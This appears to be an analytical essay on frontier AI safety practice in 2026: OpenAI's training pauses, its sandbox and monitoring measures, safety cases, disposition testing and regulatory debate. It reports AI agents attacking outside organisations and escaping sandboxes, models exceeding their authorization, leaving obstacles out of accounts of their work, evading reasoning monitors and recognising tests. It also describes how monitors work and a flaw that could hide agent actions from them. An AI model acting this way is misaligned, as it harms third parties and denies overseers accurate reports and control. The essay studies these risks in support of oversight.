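OpenAI's pause in August came closer to an if-then commitment. After its agents attacked Hugging Face and early evidence emerged that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. When it announced the pause, its largest planned run was still on hold while it checked the model's behaviour and its own safeguards in smaller-scale training.

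OpenAI used the pause to tighten its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring. Small programs inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

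Despite these measures, another escape occurred in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. During the pause, it set teams of agents to break out of its systems, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

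Outsiders have to take some of this on trust. During a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

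OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September is the most relevant to hostile goals, because it concerned the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). None of the capabilities OpenAI tracks covers these faults.

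OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, it does not show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1.

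### Testing what a model tends to do

Most thresholds concern what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities. Even Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on whether a system has enough access and skill to carry out sabotage "if directed toward this goal". Evidence that the model lacks a tendency to deceive or sabotage is part of the recommended response, not the threshold. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework is a partial exception. It covers some models that are used only inside the company, and does so because they might get round human oversight.

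Developers had good reason to test ability first. A model that cannot break into a company's servers will not do so, whatever its goals, and the same tests show how much it could help a criminal. Once a model passes the threshold, as Astra has in cybersecurity, safety depends instead on what the model tends to do and on whether safeguards would stop it.

Tests of disposition check whether a model misbehaves when given the chance. Researchers may offer it a shortcut that breaks the rules, tell it that someone is about to replace it, or give it an impossible task and see whether it admits failure. They also compare its written reasoning with its actions and look for signs of hidden aims in its internal activity. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about the kinds of behaviour these tests look for, including attempts to "resist shutdown" and to "conceal or manipulate information", according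 to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (The Straits Times, 2026).

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of situations, but never when it recognises a test, and researchers run 200 independent tests.

| Tests the model recognises | Chance of seeing any misbehaviour in 200 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
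|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | about 150 |
| 50% | 87% | about 300 |
| 90% | 33% | about 1,500 |
| 99% | 4% | about 15,000 |

If the model recognises every test of a certain kind, running more of them doesn't help. Passing them is weak evidence that the model is safe, much as a developer's failure to see a route to hostile goals is weak evidence that none exists if he has hardly looked for one.

OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that unless OpenAI changes course, future versions will always know when they are in a test. That goes further than the evidence. Recognising a test also doesn't prove bad intent, since honest people drive more carefully during a driving test. But it means developers need evidence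 from real use, where the model has no test to recognise.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

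A safety case differs from a simple threshold mainly when the evidence is unclear. A simple threshold lets a developer carry on until a test shows danger, while a safety case requires the developer to show that the system is safe before carrying on. Anthropic's biological weapons tests could neither establish nor exclude a high risk, so a simple threshold would let the company continue and a safety case would not. A safety case can also cover the model's disposition directly, because the developer has to explain why the model would not do harm even if it could.

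One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. On their own, these make such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

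Combining alignment tests with experience of earlier models is reasonable if the two would fail for different reasons. But that experience presumably rests partly on similar tests, so a model that can tell when it is being tested could undermine both. Anthropic lists this ability among the report's limitations.

The value of a safety case depends on the people who judge it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that independent bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Amodei's November essay also calls for a law placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

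### The case against heavy preparation

Preparation takes money and time. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, and the company says that stricter security has significantly delayed its research. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026). But attacks also cause harm, and since July OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

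Planning for catastrophe can also draw attention away from harm that is already happening. In 2025 OpenAI stopped testing models for persuasion and manipulation before release, and said it would deal with such risks through its rules for users and monitoring. In TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, the researcher Courtney Radsch warned of the consequences for children and others who are easy to mislead. Her criticism seems fair, though it is a reason to track both kinds of harm. Agents that exceed their instructions are already a problem, and many measures that would catch a hostile agent would also catch a careless one.

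Ng's complaint that regulation would shut out free competitors is harder to answer. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, and a rule based on dangerous capabilities would at first affect only a few rich companies. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind closed ones. A capability rule would soon apply to open-model developers too, while an exemption for small firms could leave equally dangerous models unregulated. Public funding for tests and shared safety tools would reduce the burden, but regulators would still have to decide whether to exempt small firms.

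Rules may also rest on wrong guesses about which danger will appear first. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and a legislature could not have kept up. These are good reasons not to write particular tests into law. They are weaker reasons not to require companies to report incidents or let outsiders examine their evidence, because neither requirement depends on guessing correctly.

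### Precautions that suit both sides

Secure sandboxes, limits on what an agent can access, monitoring of its actions and a reliable way to stop it are worth having even if neural networks never acquire a hostile goal, because they also protect against ordinary mistakes and criminals. Ng calls control of AI a set of engineering problems, and LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, so both should want these precautions. Prompt disclosure of incidents is also worthwhile, because the aviation industry, which Ng admires, learns from investigating its accidents.

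Testing what models tend to do is also worthwhile whether or not one expects them to develop hostile goals. A customer wants to know whether an agent will hide a failed task, whatever the cause. People who don't expect such goals can use good tests to show that their confidence is justified.

Long compulsory delays are much harder to justify to both sides. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that Amodei wants US law to require 60 to 90 days between generations of AI. Such a rule would delay every new model, and much of its benefit would depend on whether there are dangers that only extra time would reveal. A developer who doubts such dangers exist could still accept a delay that begins when a model fails a test and ends when outsiders confirm the repair.
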